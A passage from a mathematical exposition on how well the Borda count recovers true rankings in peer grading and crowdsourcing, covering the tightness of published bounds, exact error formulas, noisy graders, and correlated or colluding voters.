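Nearly all pairs of papers come from different groups, so η(G) is close to the square root of the first value in each row. The limits are higher because they allow for the worst case, in which A and B share all their companions. The published limit for general graphs would give 71.0 in the last row.

The method is cautious even for two papers in the same group of 31. Each paper in a group is compared with every other once, so under perfect grading A always comes out ahead. But if the two are the 300th and 600th papers, the method's bound on P(W ≤ 0) is still 90 per cent.

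### Misprints in the published proof

The original proof has an inequality the wrong way round. Both the preprint and the version that Caragiannis and colleagues published at a conference in 2015 state that β is at most k(k − 2)/√(2θ), but it should be "at least". This is because k(k − 1) − λ is at least k(k − 2) when the overlap is at most k. A lower bound on β is also what the proof needs, since its next line divides by β². The rest of the calculation is correct once the inequality is reversed.

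The other misprint concerns random graphs, where the simulated error also falls like 1/k. Caragiannis and colleagues write that they believe η(G) is O(k²) for these graphs but could not prove it. This must be a slip, because their own bound for arbitrary k-regular graphs, O(k^(3/2)), is already stronger. An O(k²) bound would also be useless, since dividing it by k² gives an error bound that does not shrink as k grows. They presumably meant that η(G) is O(k), or that θ is O(k²).

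The preprint's exact formula for the Gaussian integral also has β in two places where it should have δ. The conference version omits the proof of that step. The inequality derived from the formula is still correct, as the substitution above shows.

### Random graphs

A guarantee for random graphs matters because Caragiannis and colleagues recommend them in practice, and in their 2016 paper they describe the ban on cycles of length 4 as a technical constraint that only the analysis required. The shorter argument for η(G) comes close to removing it. The sum of a² exceeds the sum of a only where two papers share more than one student, and each such repeat creates cycles of length 4. If the graph contains C of these cycles, averaging over all papers gives

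η(G) ≤ 4√(k(k − 1) + 4C/n).

With C = 0 this is the limit for girth 6. For k = 6, Dehghan and Banihashemi's formula gives an expected C of about 156 for any class size, so for n = 1,000 the limit rises only from 21.9 to 22.1. For any fixed k, 4C/n vanishes as the class grows, so a random graph in a large enough class, where "large enough" depends on k, has the same guarantee of 1 − O(1/k) as a graph of girth 6. The cycle count also assumes that all k-regular graphs are equally likely, which is not quite true if the organiser builds the graph by drawing one matching after another.

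The 2016 proof shows that results in a finite class approach the infinite-population formula, and it also covers random graphs and noisy workers. But its error term is too large to guarantee anything about a real class, whereas the 2015 theorem, with bundles of six, applies to every class of at least 92.

### An average over placements

The theorem concerns the expected fraction of pairs recovered, averaged over all the ways of placing the papers. An organiser places them only once, and the theorem gives very little assurance that this one result will not be far below average. By Markov's inequality, the share of wrong pairs is at least twice its expected value with probability at most one half.

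The bound for functions of a random order in the previous section gives a stronger result for large classes. Swapping the places of two papers can change the scores of only those two and their companions, at most 2k(k − 1) + 2 papers. Each of these papers belongs to n − 1 pairs, so a swap changes the recovered fraction by at most (4k(k − 1) + 4)/n, which is 124/n for bundles of six. The bound then implies that, with probability at least 95 per cent, the recovered fraction is within about 337/√n of its average. This margin is 3.4 percentage points for a class of 100 million and 34 points for a class of a million. For a class of 1,000 it exceeds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

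The simulated results vary far less. Caragiannis and colleagues simulated 500 exams with 1,000 papers, bundles of eight and perfect grading, drawing a new random graph and placement each time. The fraction of pairs Borda recovered stayed between 93.7 and 94.7 per cent.

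## How far the proven bound lies from actual performance

In simulations with bundles of eight, Borda gets about 6 per cent of the pairs wrong. For bundles of size k and graphs of girth at least 6, the theorem bounds the expected share of wrong pairs by 16√(3π)/k, or about 49/k. At k = 8 the bound is 614 per cent, so it guarantees nothing.

The guarantee is positive only from k = 50 and beats guessing only from k = 99. For arbitrary graphs, the bound is 48√(2π)/√k, about 120/√k, which is vacuous below k = 14,477. At that k, the theorem's condition on class size requires about 629 million students, each ranking 14,477 papers. In his 2017 survey, Caragiannis calls the constants "rather huge", and a later paper by Caragiannis and colleagues describes the bound as "of theoretical interest only".

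Part of the excess comes from the last line of the proof. Just before it, the limit for girth 6 is

√(2π) · (k − 1)/(k(k − 2)²) · 4√(k(k − 1)).

Multiplied by k, this expression is largest at k = 3, where it equals 49.1, and it falls towards 4√(2π), or about 10.0, as k grows. Caragiannis and colleagues wanted one constant for all k ≥ 3, so they had to use the value at k = 3. The longer expression gives a positive guarantee from k = 13 and one better than guessing from k = 23, but at k = 6 its limit is still 286 per cent.

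The corresponding guarantee for arbitrary graphs is positive from k = 206, or from k = 106 with the smaller limit on η(G) in the previous section. The published constant is again twice as large as necessary, since 24√(2π) would work for every k ≥ 3.

### A Borda score as a count of coin tosses

In a very large class, the exact error under perfect grading is easy to calculate. As in the proof that Borda is optimal, let x be a paper's place in the true order, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. The paper's m = k(k − 1) comparisons are then independent trials, each won with probability 1 − x, and its score is k plus a binomial count:

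P(w wins) = C(m, w) · (1 − x)^w · x^(m − w).

The formula for types in the section on the Borda score leads to the same result, because every type with w wins has the same powers of x and 1 − x, and the constants for those types add up to C(m, w).

Two papers at places x < y come out in the wrong order if the worse one has more wins, and half the time if they tie. Averaging over all pairs gives the expected error:

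2 ∫₀¹ ∫ₓ¹ [ P(W_y > W_x) + ½ P(W_y = W_x) ] dy dx,

where W_x and W_y are independent binomial counts. For k = 6 this gives the 92.01 per cent recovery that Caragiannis and colleagues predicted by summing over all types. Their prediction was equally accurate for particular kinds of pairs in simulated exams with 10,000 students.

| Pairs counted, k = 6 | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 92.01% | 92.02% |
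| At least one paper in the top 10 per cent | 96.94% | 96.95% |
| At least one paper in the top half | 94.13% | 94.14% |
| At least 2 per cent of the class apart | 93.57% | 93.57% |
| At least 5 per cent of the class apart | 95.47% | 95.47% |

The dependence between opponents, which made the martingale proof necessary, therefore hardly affects the average result.

### The error is about 0.44/k

A normal approximation turns the double integral into a short formula. Write d = y − x for the distance between the two papers. The better paper's average lead is md, and the variance of the lead is m[x(1 − x) + y(1 − y)]. Most errors involve papers that are close together, so we can replace the variance by 2m · x(1 − x). The probability of a wrong order is then about

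Φ(−d√m / √(2x(1 − x))),

where Φ(−z) is the chance that a normal variable falls at least z standard deviations below its average. The area under Φ(−z) for z from zero to infinity is 1/√(2π). Integrating over d therefore gives

√(x(1 − x)) / √(πm).

This is largest in the middle of the class, where comparisons are least predictable. Integrating over x gives another factor of π/8, and multiplying by the 2 in front of the double integral gives

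error ≈ √π / (4√(k(k − 1))) ≈ 0.44/k.

In the complete design, a paper's score is k plus k times a binomial count with k − 1 trials. The average lead is unchanged, but its standard deviation is √k times as large, as the section on the assignment graph explained, and so is the error:

error ≈ √π / (4√(k − 1)) ≈ 0.44/√(k − 1).

The approximation is worse here because the scores are coarse. With k = 4, for example, a paper has three opponents and only four possible scores.

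An exact formula avoids this problem. Suppose two groups of N papers are each in the correct order internally, and Borda ties papers that hold the same place in their groups. With random placement, every way of interleaving the two groups in the true order is equally likely. For N = 2 there are six interleavings of a₁, a₂ with b₁, b₂. Borda gets each of the two tied pairs wrong half the time, for an average of one wrong pair. It also gets one untied pair wrong in the two interleavings where both papers of one group are better than both papers of the other. Of the four cross-group pairs, an average of 4/3 are wrong, or one third.

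For general N, we can draw an interleaving as a path across an N × N grid, with a step to the right for each paper from the first group and a step up for each paper from the second. The number of wrong pairs, with ties counted as half, is the area between the path and the diagonal. Averaging over all paths gives

error = 4^N / (4N · C(2N, N)).

In the complete design, N = k. For girth 6, N = k(k − 1) + 1, because a paper and its k(k − 1) opponents form a random group in which the paper's number of wins gives its rank. For large N, the formula approaches √π/(4√N), which is nearly the same as the normal approximation.

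The table compares both formulas with the percentages that Caragiannis and colleagues found in simulations of about 1,000 papers.

| k | Random graph, simulated | Exact | Normal | Complete design, simulated | Exact | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| 6 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| 8 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
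| 12 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

The exact formula is within 0.2 percentage points of every simulated value. The normal formula is good enough for random graphs but up to 2.7 points too low for the complete design. The theorem therefore has the right dependence on k in both cases, but its constants are too large by a factor of about 110 for girth 6 and about 270 for the complete design.

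### Where the proof loses its precision

For large k, the longer expression gives an error limit of 10.0/k, which is 22.6 times the actual error of 0.44/k. Most of this factor comes from the exponent in the Azuma-Hoeffding bound, exp(−E²/(2θ)), where E is the average lead. In a normal approximation, the variance of the lead would replace θ. That variance is at most k(k − 1)/2, but θ can be as large as 16k(k − 1) in the proof, which is 32 times as much. The error limit grows with the square root of θ, so this difference raises the limit by a factor of 5.7.

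The exponent in the bound can be made four times larger without any new estimates, because the proof's limit on the size of each martingale step also limits the step's range. A step is the difference of two products, and the second factor in each is an indicator (1 if the new companion is worse than the paper, otherwise 0) minus its average. Whatever happened earlier, this factor takes only two values, which are 1 apart, so the first product covers an interval no longer than max(a, 1) and the second covers one no longer than max(b, 1). The sum of these two maxima is the limit the proof already uses for the size of the step. The range version of Azuma-Hoeffding then gives exp(−2E²/θ), the fourth power of the published bound. For the 300th and 600th of 1,000 papers with k = 6, this lowers the limit on the chance of a tie or reversal from 84.5 to 51.0 per cent.

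The step limits themselves are also too generous for most classes. When a companion meets only the 300th paper, the first step of the martingale lies between −0.69 and +0.31. Its range is 1.00, but the proof allows 2. In general, under girth 6, the range of a step is at most

1 + k(k − 1)/(n − 2k(k − 1) − 2).

With bundles of six, this equals 2 in a class of 92, the smallest that the theorem covers, and 1.03 in a class of 1,000. Covering the smallest classes makes the proof's bound weaker for all the others. A companion that shares a bundle with each of the two papers has a range of at most 1, while the proof uses a limit of 4, because its effects on their scores partly cancel.

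There are at most 2k(k − 1) companions, so in a large class the squared ranges add up to about 2k(k − 1). The limit on the chance of a tie or reversal becomes about exp(−k(k − 1)y²), where y is the distance between the two papers as a share of the class. Averaging over all pairs as before gives an error of at most

√π / √(k(k − 1)) ≈ 1.8/k.

For 1,000 papers and bundles of six, with the small corrections for class size, this bound guarantees that Borda recovers at least 66 per cent of the pairs. Evaluating the integral over distances exactly raises the guarantee to 70 per cent, which is no longer vacuous but still well below the actual 92 per cent.

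| Version of the limit, girth 6 | Error for large k | Smallest k that beats guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Published theorem | 49.1/k | 99 |
| Line before the final constants | 10.0/k | 23 |
| Range form, same step limits | 5.0/k | 13 |
| Range form, actual ranges, large class | 1.8/k | 5 |
| Binomial model (actual error) | 0.44/k | 2 |

A factor of 4 remains between the last two rows. Most of it, a factor of π, comes from the exponential bound on the normal tail, because the area under exp(−z²/2) over all distances is π times the area under the tail itself. For two papers with almost no distance between them, for example, the bound on the error probability is 100 per cent, while the true figure is 50. The remaining factor of 4/π, or 1.27, arises because the ranges use the largest variance, that of a paper in the middle of the class, for every paper.

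Inequalities that use variances can reduce this last loss. *On Refined Versions of the Azuma-Hoeffding Inequality with Applications in Information Theory* (2011) considers steps of size at most d and variance at most γd². In one of its examples, the exponent is 1/γ times the one in Azuma's inequality. For a companion that is ranked with only one of the two papers, the published proof uses d = 2 and the variance is at most about 1/4, so γ is about 1/16.

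Once the ranges are correct, however, using variances tightens the bound only for papers near the top or bottom of the class, whose variances are small. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) extends Serfling's bound to a Bernstein form, which is typically tighter when the variance is small. The table gives bounds on the probability of a tie or reversal for two pairs from a class of 1,000 with k = 6, when the papers in each pair share no companions.

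| Method | 300th and 600th | 10th and 110th |
|---|---|---|
| Published proof | 84.5% | 98.2% |
| Range form, same step limits | 51.0% | 92.9% |
| Range form, actual ranges | 8.0% | 75.8% |
| Freedman's inequality, using variances | 8.9% | 37% |
| Actual probability, approximately | 1% | 7% |

For the first pair, Freedman's inequality is slightly worse than the range form. For the second, it halves the limit.

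### Choosing the bundle size

An organiser can use the exact formula to choose how many papers each student should rank. The table shows the smallest k that reaches a given recovered fraction in a large class under perfect grading, and the smallest k for which the theorem's longer expression would guarantee it.

| Pairs recovered | Random or girth-6 graph | Complete design | Guaranteed for girth 6 |
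|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 20 | 103 |
| 95% | 10 | 79 | 204 |
| 99% | 45 | 1,964 | 1,006 |

Someone who relied on the guarantee would ask for about twenty times as much grading per student as necessary. The entry of 45 applies only to classes much larger than 2,000, because in smaller classes the opponents are not close to independent draws.

The gain from each extra paper also shrinks, from 1.2 per cent of the pairs when going from six papers to seven to 0.3 per cent when going from twelve to thirteen. Caragiannis warns that long bundles may frustrate students, who then give up or grade at random. The formula leaves this out. It also assumes that nobody makes a mistake, so it gives an upper limit.

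The theorem is more useful for choosing between designs. It covers every k-regular graph, including ones nobody has simulated, and it points to repeated companions as the danger. Because it gives only an upper limit, it cannot prove that a design with many repeats does badly, but the formula for the complete design, which has many repeats, shows that this one does.

The normal approximation also extends to designs between the two extremes. If every paper has the same overlaps λ with its companions, the variance of its score is proportional to Σλ², and the error is about

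0.44 · √(Σλ²) / (k(k − 1)).

Suppose an organiser wants to double-mark by having two students rank each bundle of six. Each paper then belongs to three different bundles and meets 15 opponents twice, so Σλ² is 15 × 4 = 60 instead of 30. The formula gives an error of 11.4 per cent, and the exact calculation with N = 16 gives 11.2. Under perfect grading, double marking lowers the recovered fraction from 92 to about 89 per cent for the same amount of work. If papers have different numbers of graders, or if the class is small, the organiser should instead simulate the actual assignment by repeatedly placing a known order on the graph at random and counting the pairs that Borda gets right.

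## When the workers make mistakes

Borda recovers 92 per cent of the pairs with bundles of six only if every student ranks her papers in the true order. Mistakes add noise to the scores and shrink a better paper's average lead, because some of its points go to worse papers. Having every worker rank all the items isolates the effect of mistakes, because no item's score then depends on which opponents it happens to face.

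### Every worker ranks everything

Suppose N workers independently rank the same n items, and item A is truly better than item B. Let D be the points that one worker gives A minus the points she gives B, and let g be its average, the score gap per worker. D lies between −(n − 1) and n − 1, so its range is 2(n − 1). Borda ties or reverses the pair only if the sum of the N differences falls Ng below its average. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most

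exp(−2(Ng)² / (N · 4(n − 1)²)) = exp(−Ng² / (2(n − 1)²)).

For ten items and a gap of one point, the bound on the error probability for a pair is exp(−N/162), which falls to 1 per cent with about 750 workers. Being 99 per cent sure of all 45 pairs at once takes about 1,360 workers if we add up the 45 error probabilities (the union bound). We can reduce this to about 1,100 by adding up only the probabilities for the nine pairs of neighbours, since a list with all its neighbours in the right order is right throughout.

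These figures are far too high. The nine gaps between neighbours add up to the expected difference between the best and the worst item, which is at most 9. If every gap is at least 1, they must all equal 1, and every worker must put the best item first and the worst last. The same reasoning applies to the items in between, so nobody ever makes a mistake and one worker would be enough. The bound gives 1,100 because it uses only the gap and the range, and the range would be the same for a worker who sometimes puts A first and B last.

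Under Mallows noise, Hoeffding's bound can require far more workers than the normal approximation does. A Mallows worker with a long list behaves as if she filled it from the top, giving each place to the best remaining item with probability 1 − φ, to the second best with probability (1 − φ)φ, and so on. If A is the best item and B the second best, she puts A before B with probability 1/(1 + φ), and whichever comes first, the other follows 1/(1 − φ) places later on average. At φ = 0.5, the probability is 2/3 and the average distance is 2 places, so A's expected Borda score exceeds B's by (2/3 − 1/3) × 2, or two thirds of a point. To limit the chance of misordering this pair to 1 per cent, Hoeffding's bound requires about 1,700 workers for a list of ten items and about 203,000 for a list of a hundred. By the normal approximation, about 68 workers are enough, however long the list is.

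A sharper guarantee comes from Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019), in *Who is in Your Top Three?*, who use the whole distribution of D instead of its range. For any points system and independent workers, they show that the chance of reversing a pair is at most exp(−rN), where

r = −min over z of log E[exp(zD)].

The bound holds for every N, and for large N no greater r would be valid. For the two best items at φ = 0.5, r is 0.039, which guarantees an error below 1 per cent with 119 workers. Garg and colleagues needed this precision to compare real ballots. In one set of election data, asking 400 voters for one favourite each identified the best candidate 80 per cent of the time, and asking for two favourites did so 99.9 per cent of the time.

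Researchers who study voting rules usually ask how many rankings a rule needs to find the whole true order under Mallows noise. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the workers' rankings, needs the fewest. Kemeny is one of the pairwise-majority consistent rules, which return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever such a ranking exists. With an allowed error probability ε, all these rules need on the order of ln(n/ε) workers, and no rule's requirement can grow more slowly. Plurality, which counts only first places, needs far more workers because the worst items almost never come first, so their counts rarely separate them. For 20 items and φ = 0.5, it needs at least 32,768 workers even with an allowed error probability of 1/4.

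The proof for Borda gives a number of workers on the order of n² ln(n/ε), using Hoeffding's inequality and the fact that neighbours in the true order have a gap of at least (1 − φ)/2. The n² again comes from the range of D. But under Mallows noise, the chance that an item lands s or more places too low is at most φ^s/(1 − φ), so D is rarely large, and a version of Bernstein's inequality for such quantities removes the n². For a fixed φ, Borda therefore also needs only on the order of ln(n/ε) workers. In a related result, Braverman and Mossel's *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) shows that an item's average position over N rankings very probably differs from its true position by at most on the order of ln n/(N · ln(1/φ)) places.

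Majority voting still has an advantage by a constant factor. For the two best items at φ = 0.5, a majority vote on the pair guarantees an error below 1 per cent with 79 workers, while the same guarantee for Borda takes 119. Borda does worse because it weights each worker's vote by the number of places between the two items, and for neighbours in the true ranking that number carries no information about which is better.

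### Voters who each have their own true ranking

The advantage can become a weakness if the workers do not share one true order. Kahng, Lee and colleagues met this case in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, while building a system to help a non-profit decide which food pantry or housing authority should receive each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each answered about 100 questions that asked them to choose between two recipients, each described by seven features, such as distance from the donor. The team used the answers to train a model of each person. When a donation arrives, the models predict how each person would rank hundreds of possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.

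The predicted rankings contain errors, but the voters don't share a single true ranking. Kahng and colleagues assume that each voter has her own true ranking and that the model's prediction is drawn from a Mallows distribution centered on it. A good voting rule should then give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

They found that the models predict about 90 per cent of single comparisons correctly, and they had to convert this accuracy, β, into a value of φ. If the comparisons were between neighbours, φ would be 1/9, and the model would almost never confuse items 30 places apart. They considered this too optimistic, so they treat β as the chance of ordering a voter's first and κ-th items correctly, and they prove their result for every κ. With κ = 10, an accuracy of 90 per cent gives a φ of about 0.71.

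They prove that Borda is robust once the gap is large enough. For any β above 1/2 and any ε > 0, there is a constant T such that if A's average Borda score over the voters' true rankings exceeds B's by at least 2Tκ log κ, then A also beats B on the predicted rankings with probability at least 1 − ε^N. T does not depend on the number of voters, the number of items or κ, so the required gap grows only slightly faster than κ, however long the list is.

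The proof adapts an argument by Braverman and Mossel. For B to overtake A, either A's average score must fall by s or B's must rise by s. Suppose A's falls. The N voters' predictions must then push A down by at least Ns places in total. Take any one way of dividing these places among the voters. Since the predictions are independent, its probability is at most φ^(Ns)/(1 − φ)^N, by the bound for a single ranking given above. Adding up all possible divisions gives a limit of

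( 2e · (N + Ns − 1)/(N − 1) · φ^s/(1 − φ) )^N,

and the same limit holds for B's rise. As s grows, the number of divisions raises the bracket only linearly, but φ^s shrinks it exponentially. So there is a value of s beyond which the bracket is below 1, and from there every extra voter helps. With 100 voters and φ = 0.5, the bound is vacuous for an average gap of 12 places and below one in a quadrillion for a gap of 14.

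Their simulations show that much smaller gaps are usually safe. They drew true rankings of 40 items for 100 voters, added Mallows noise many times and counted how often Borda reversed a pair. When the true rankings all scattered around one common order, Borda never reversed a pair for φ up to 0.3. At φ = 0.5 the error rate was about a tenth for the closest pairs and fell quickly as the gap widened. At φ = 0.9 it started near one half for the closest pairs. The pattern was similar when the voters' true rankings came from two groups with opposite orders.

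Kahng and colleagues prove the opposite for pairwise-majority consistent rules. They construct true rankings in which every majority is large, but the predicted rankings very probably have a different majority order. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank A first and B second out of ten items, and the other 40 rank B first and A last, with the remaining items in the same order for everyone. A beats B by 60 votes to 40. At φ = 0.5, a prediction reverses neighbours one time in three, so only about 40 of the 60 predictions still have A above B. The other 40 predictions almost never put A above B, because those voters rank the two nine places apart. B therefore wins the predicted vote by about 60 to 40, and this outcome becomes more certain with more voters.

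Borda avoids the reversal here because it puts B first with or without noise, although 60 per cent of people prefer A. On the true rankings, with 9 points for first place and 0 for last, A averages 5.4 points and B averages 8.4. Borda is robust because it gives little weight to narrow preferences, which are the ones that prediction errors destroy. Whether a narrow preference of 60 people should count for less than a strong preference of 40 is a question of fairness that statistics cannot settle. Kahng and colleagues also say that the two theorems are not directly comparable, because they measure margins differently. They chose Borda for the food system partly because it is easy to explain. The screen shows the average position that each group of stakeholders gave to a recommended recipient.

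### Small bundles with noisy graders

In a peer-graded exam, both the graders' mistakes and the random assignment of papers to graders affect the final ranking. Caragiannis and colleagues simulated both in their 2015 paper on peer grading, using 1,000 exam papers, random assignment graphs and students whose accuracy p varied. They compared Borda with random serial dictatorship (RSD) and with MC4, a rule that Dwork and colleagues proposed for merging web search results. MC4 ranks items by a random walk. From its current item, the walk picks another item at random and moves there if more workers prefer the new item than prefer the current one. Otherwise it stays. Items where the walk spends more time rank higher.

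| Students' accuracy p | Borda, k = 5 | RSD, k = 5 | MC4, k = 5 | Borda, k = 8 | RSD, k = 8 | MC4, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 81.6 | 70.2 | 78.4 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 84.3 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 84.9 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 91.1 | 80.1 | 86.5 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 88.6 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 93.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 89.6 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| always 1 | 90.4 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 | 97.2 | 96.4 |

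Borda is the worst of the three rules with perfect graders, but it is already the best when accuracies range from 0.9 to 1. Under the heaviest noise, where accuracies range from pure guessing to perfect, Borda at k = 8 loses 5.9 points, RSD loses 23.2, and MC4 falls between them. With so few comparisons per paper, hardly any two papers share more than one grader, so MC4's majority on a pair is nearly always one student's opinion. Borda pools all of a paper's comparisons into one score.

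In 500 simulated exams at k = 8, RSD's results also became erratic from one exam to the next under the heaviest noise, while Borda's varied about as much as they did under perfect grading. Caragiannis and colleagues also tried rules that give more weight to the rankings of students who did well themselves, but saw no significant improvement. They suspect that k is too small for such rules to identify the good graders.

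### A field experiment with 136 students

Real students may not follow the formula used for the simulated ones. To find out, Caragiannis and colleagues ran the experiment described in the first section, using artificial exam papers. They wrote 16 answers to the first question, 12 to the second and 8 to the third, ranging from excellent to blank, and sorted the answers to each question into five to seven levels of correctness. The students ranked the papers they were given for a bonus grade and sat the ordinary mid-term exam.

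The table shows where the students put the papers, in per cent.

| True place in the bundle | Put 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 46.3 | 20.5 | 16.1 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 2nd | 25.7 | 31.6 | 19.1 | 11.7 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 3rd | 10.2 | 22.7 | 25.7 | 19.1 | 13.9 | 8.0 |
| 4th | 5.8 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 24.2 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| 5th | 5.8 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 16.1 |
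| 6th | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 | 52.2 |

The students were good at identifying the best and worst papers but poor at ordering the middle ones. The best paper's average position was 2.1 and the worst paper's was 4.9, so each step in the true ranking changed a paper's score by 0.56 points on average, compared with one point under perfect grading. The fourth and fifth papers differed by only 0.25 points.

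Grading skill also followed exam results less closely than in the simulations. Students with excellent exam marks graded very well. Most of the others ranged evenly from average to excellent as graders, whatever their marks, and a few graded badly.

The team then simulated classes of 10,000 students who behaved like these 136. The best possible type-ordering rule, computed from the table above, should recover 80.01 per cent of all pairs, against 79.57 per cent for Borda. Knowing exactly how the students err would improve the result by less than half a percentage point. For pairs with at least one paper from the top tenth of the class, the best rule should recover 87.61 per cent and Borda 87.18 per cent. Perfect graders would reach 96.94 per cent.

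Students may make more mistakes when they rank ordinary exam papers, because one paper is often better on one question and worse on another, so graders can disagree about the order. The experiment's bundles left out such pairs. But practice at ranking could make mistakes rarer.

### How mistakes change the 1/k law

The theorem behind Borda's 1 − O(1/k) guarantee covers only perfect graders. Caragiannis and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they believed their martingale argument could be extended to Mallows noise, with more dependencies to control, but they did not do so. The method of bounded differences already shows what to expect from the workers' mistakes.

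Once the assignment is fixed, the workers' mistakes are independent of one another. A worker who ranks A but not B can give A anything from 1 to k points, so she can move the difference between their scores over a range of k − 1. A worker who ranks both can move it over a range of 2(k − 1). If λ workers rank both papers, then 2(k − λ) rank exactly one of them, and the sum of the squared ranges is

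2(k − λ)(k − 1)² + 4λ(k − 1)² = 2(k − 1)²(k + λ).

Let E be A's average lead for this assignment, averaged over the workers' mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the mistakes wipe out the lead with probability at most

exp(−E² / ((k + λ)(k − 1)²)).

The lead grows like k² and the denominator like k³, so the exponent grows only like k, whereas the exponent for the random assignment grows like k². Averaged over all pairs, the slower growth gives an error bound of order 1/√k instead of 1/k. Mistakes also shrink the lead. Under Mallows noise, each place of true difference within a bundle is worth at least (1 − φ)/2 points, by the same fact that gave the sample size for Borda above, so the lead keeps at least that fraction of its size under perfect grading. A complete proof would also have to account for the random assignment.

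Whether the true error follows 1/√k depends on the kind of mistakes workers make. A worker with a fixed φ misplaces papers by a few places whatever the bundle size, so she adds a roughly constant variance to a paper's score. Over k workers this variance grows like k, more slowly than the k² variance from randomly assigning papers to bundles. For large bundles, the error therefore falls like 1/k, as it does with perfect graders.

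Careless workers who rank at random do the damage that the bound allows for. A random position has a variance of (k² − 1)/12, so k such workers contribute a variance of the order of k³. Suppose that a tenth of the workers rank at random and all others are perfect. Repeating the normal approximation of the previous section for a very large class gives these errors:

| Bundle size k | All workers perfect | A tenth rank at random |
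|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.1% | 11.3% |
| 24 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 96 | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Without careless workers, quadrupling the number of papers per student divides the error by about four. With careless workers, going from 24 to 96 papers divides it by only 2.3, and quadrupling still larger bundles divides it by 2, as expected from a 1/√k law. For large bundles, it would help to find the careless workers and remove their rankings, even if this left fewer rankings overall.

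In the simulations with accuracies spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, the effect falls between the two cases. A worker's typical displacement is inversely proportional to her distance from pure guessing, up to a maximum of about k places. Only about one worker in k is close enough to guessing to reach that maximum, so the average variance per worker grows like k. The variance of a paper's score then grows like k², as does the variance from random assignment. The error should therefore still fall like 1/k, with a larger constant. The simulated figures are consistent with this. Under the heaviest noise, Borda gets 18.4 per cent of the pairs wrong at k = 5 and 11.7 per cent at k = 8, about twice the 9.6 and 5.8 per cent under perfect grading.

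### Errors that more votes cannot repair

All these results assume that the better item leads on average and that workers err independently. If most workers share a false belief about a pair, the better item trails on average, and Hoeffding's inequality then implies that a large crowd will very probably get the pair wrong.

One remedy is to ask people what they expect others to say. Prelec and colleagues named this method "surprisingly popular", and it picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. For example, suppose 65 per cent of people say yes when asked whether São Paulo is the capital of Brazil. They expect 90 per cent to agree with them. Those who know the capital is Brasília expect 75 per cent to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction for "yes" is about 85 per cent, well above the actual 65, so the method picks "no", which is correct.

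*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) extended the method to long lists. In its experiment, 432 Mechanical Turk workers judged 36 countries by population, 36 films by box-office earnings and 36 paintings by auction price, five at a time. Depending on the format, they gave a favourite, a set of favourites or a ranking of all five, and in most formats they also predicted other people's answers. Methods that used the predictions recovered the true order significantly better than rules that used votes alone, including Borda.

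The design of the bundles makes this a hard test for Borda in particular. Each bundle contained five items spaced six places apart in the true order, such as those ranked 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25, and the twelve bundles started at ranks 1 to 12. The six best items therefore appeared in one bundle each, and the next 24 in two. If workers made no mistakes, a Borda count that adds up points would give 5 points to each of the top six items, 4 + 5 = 9 to each item ranked 7 to 12, and 3 + 4 = 7 to each item ranked 13 to 18, placing twelve other items above the six best. Dividing wins by comparisons avoids this, so part of the measured advantage may depend on how the benchmark treated items with fewer appearances. No chain of comparisons connects any two of the six best items, so no rule could order them from the votes alone.

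Borda can also fail without any shared false belief, if some items are harder to judge than others. Suppose workers rank items by noisy impressions of their quality. Item A has a true quality of 1, but workers' impressions of it are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 2. B has a quality of 0.9 and C of 0, and everyone judges these two accurately. A beats B in 52 per cent of rankings and beats C in 69 per cent, an average of 1.21 wins per worker. B beats A in 48 per cent and always beats C, an average of 1.48. With enough workers, Borda will therefore almost certainly rank B above A, while a majority vote on each pair will almost certainly get all three pairs right.

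*Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) studies voters who influence each other. In its model, every conversation between two connected voters produces a noisy estimate of each item's quality. Each voter averages the estimates from her own conversations and ranks the items by those averages, so connected voters make related mistakes. If all estimates are equally noisy and no voter relies too heavily on one conversation, the probability that Borda finds the true order approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, whatever the network looks like. This is because a voter with few contacts shares her errors with few others, and a voter with many contacts has enough information to be right nearly always. If the noise differs between items, Borda can fail, but pairwise-majority consistent rules still succeed. Both results hold in the limit of a very large crowd, and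 neither gives the number of voters needed.

Even the majority rules fail when workers copy each other. Procaccia and colleagues describe a network in which everyone repeats the opinion of one central person, so a thousand votes contain as much information as one. Partial copying has a similar effect. If the errors of any two workers have a correlation of ρ, then N workers are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand workers are equivalent to 9.9, and no crowd, however large, is equivalent to more than ten. An organiser can correct for copying if they know who copied from whom, but not from anonymous rankings alone.

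Collusion is easier to limit in advance than to correct afterwards. In the exam with 1,000 papers and bundles of six, a student who ranks a friend's paper first in the bundle when it deserves last place adds 5 points to its score. One place in the true order is worth 0.03 points, so the favour moves the paper up by about 167 places. Random assignment makes this rare, because a student has only a 0.6 per cent chance of receiving a given friend's paper. But 30 friends who agree to help each other can expect about five of their 180 gradings to be of papers from the group.

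## Pairwise comparisons and the recovery of a complete order

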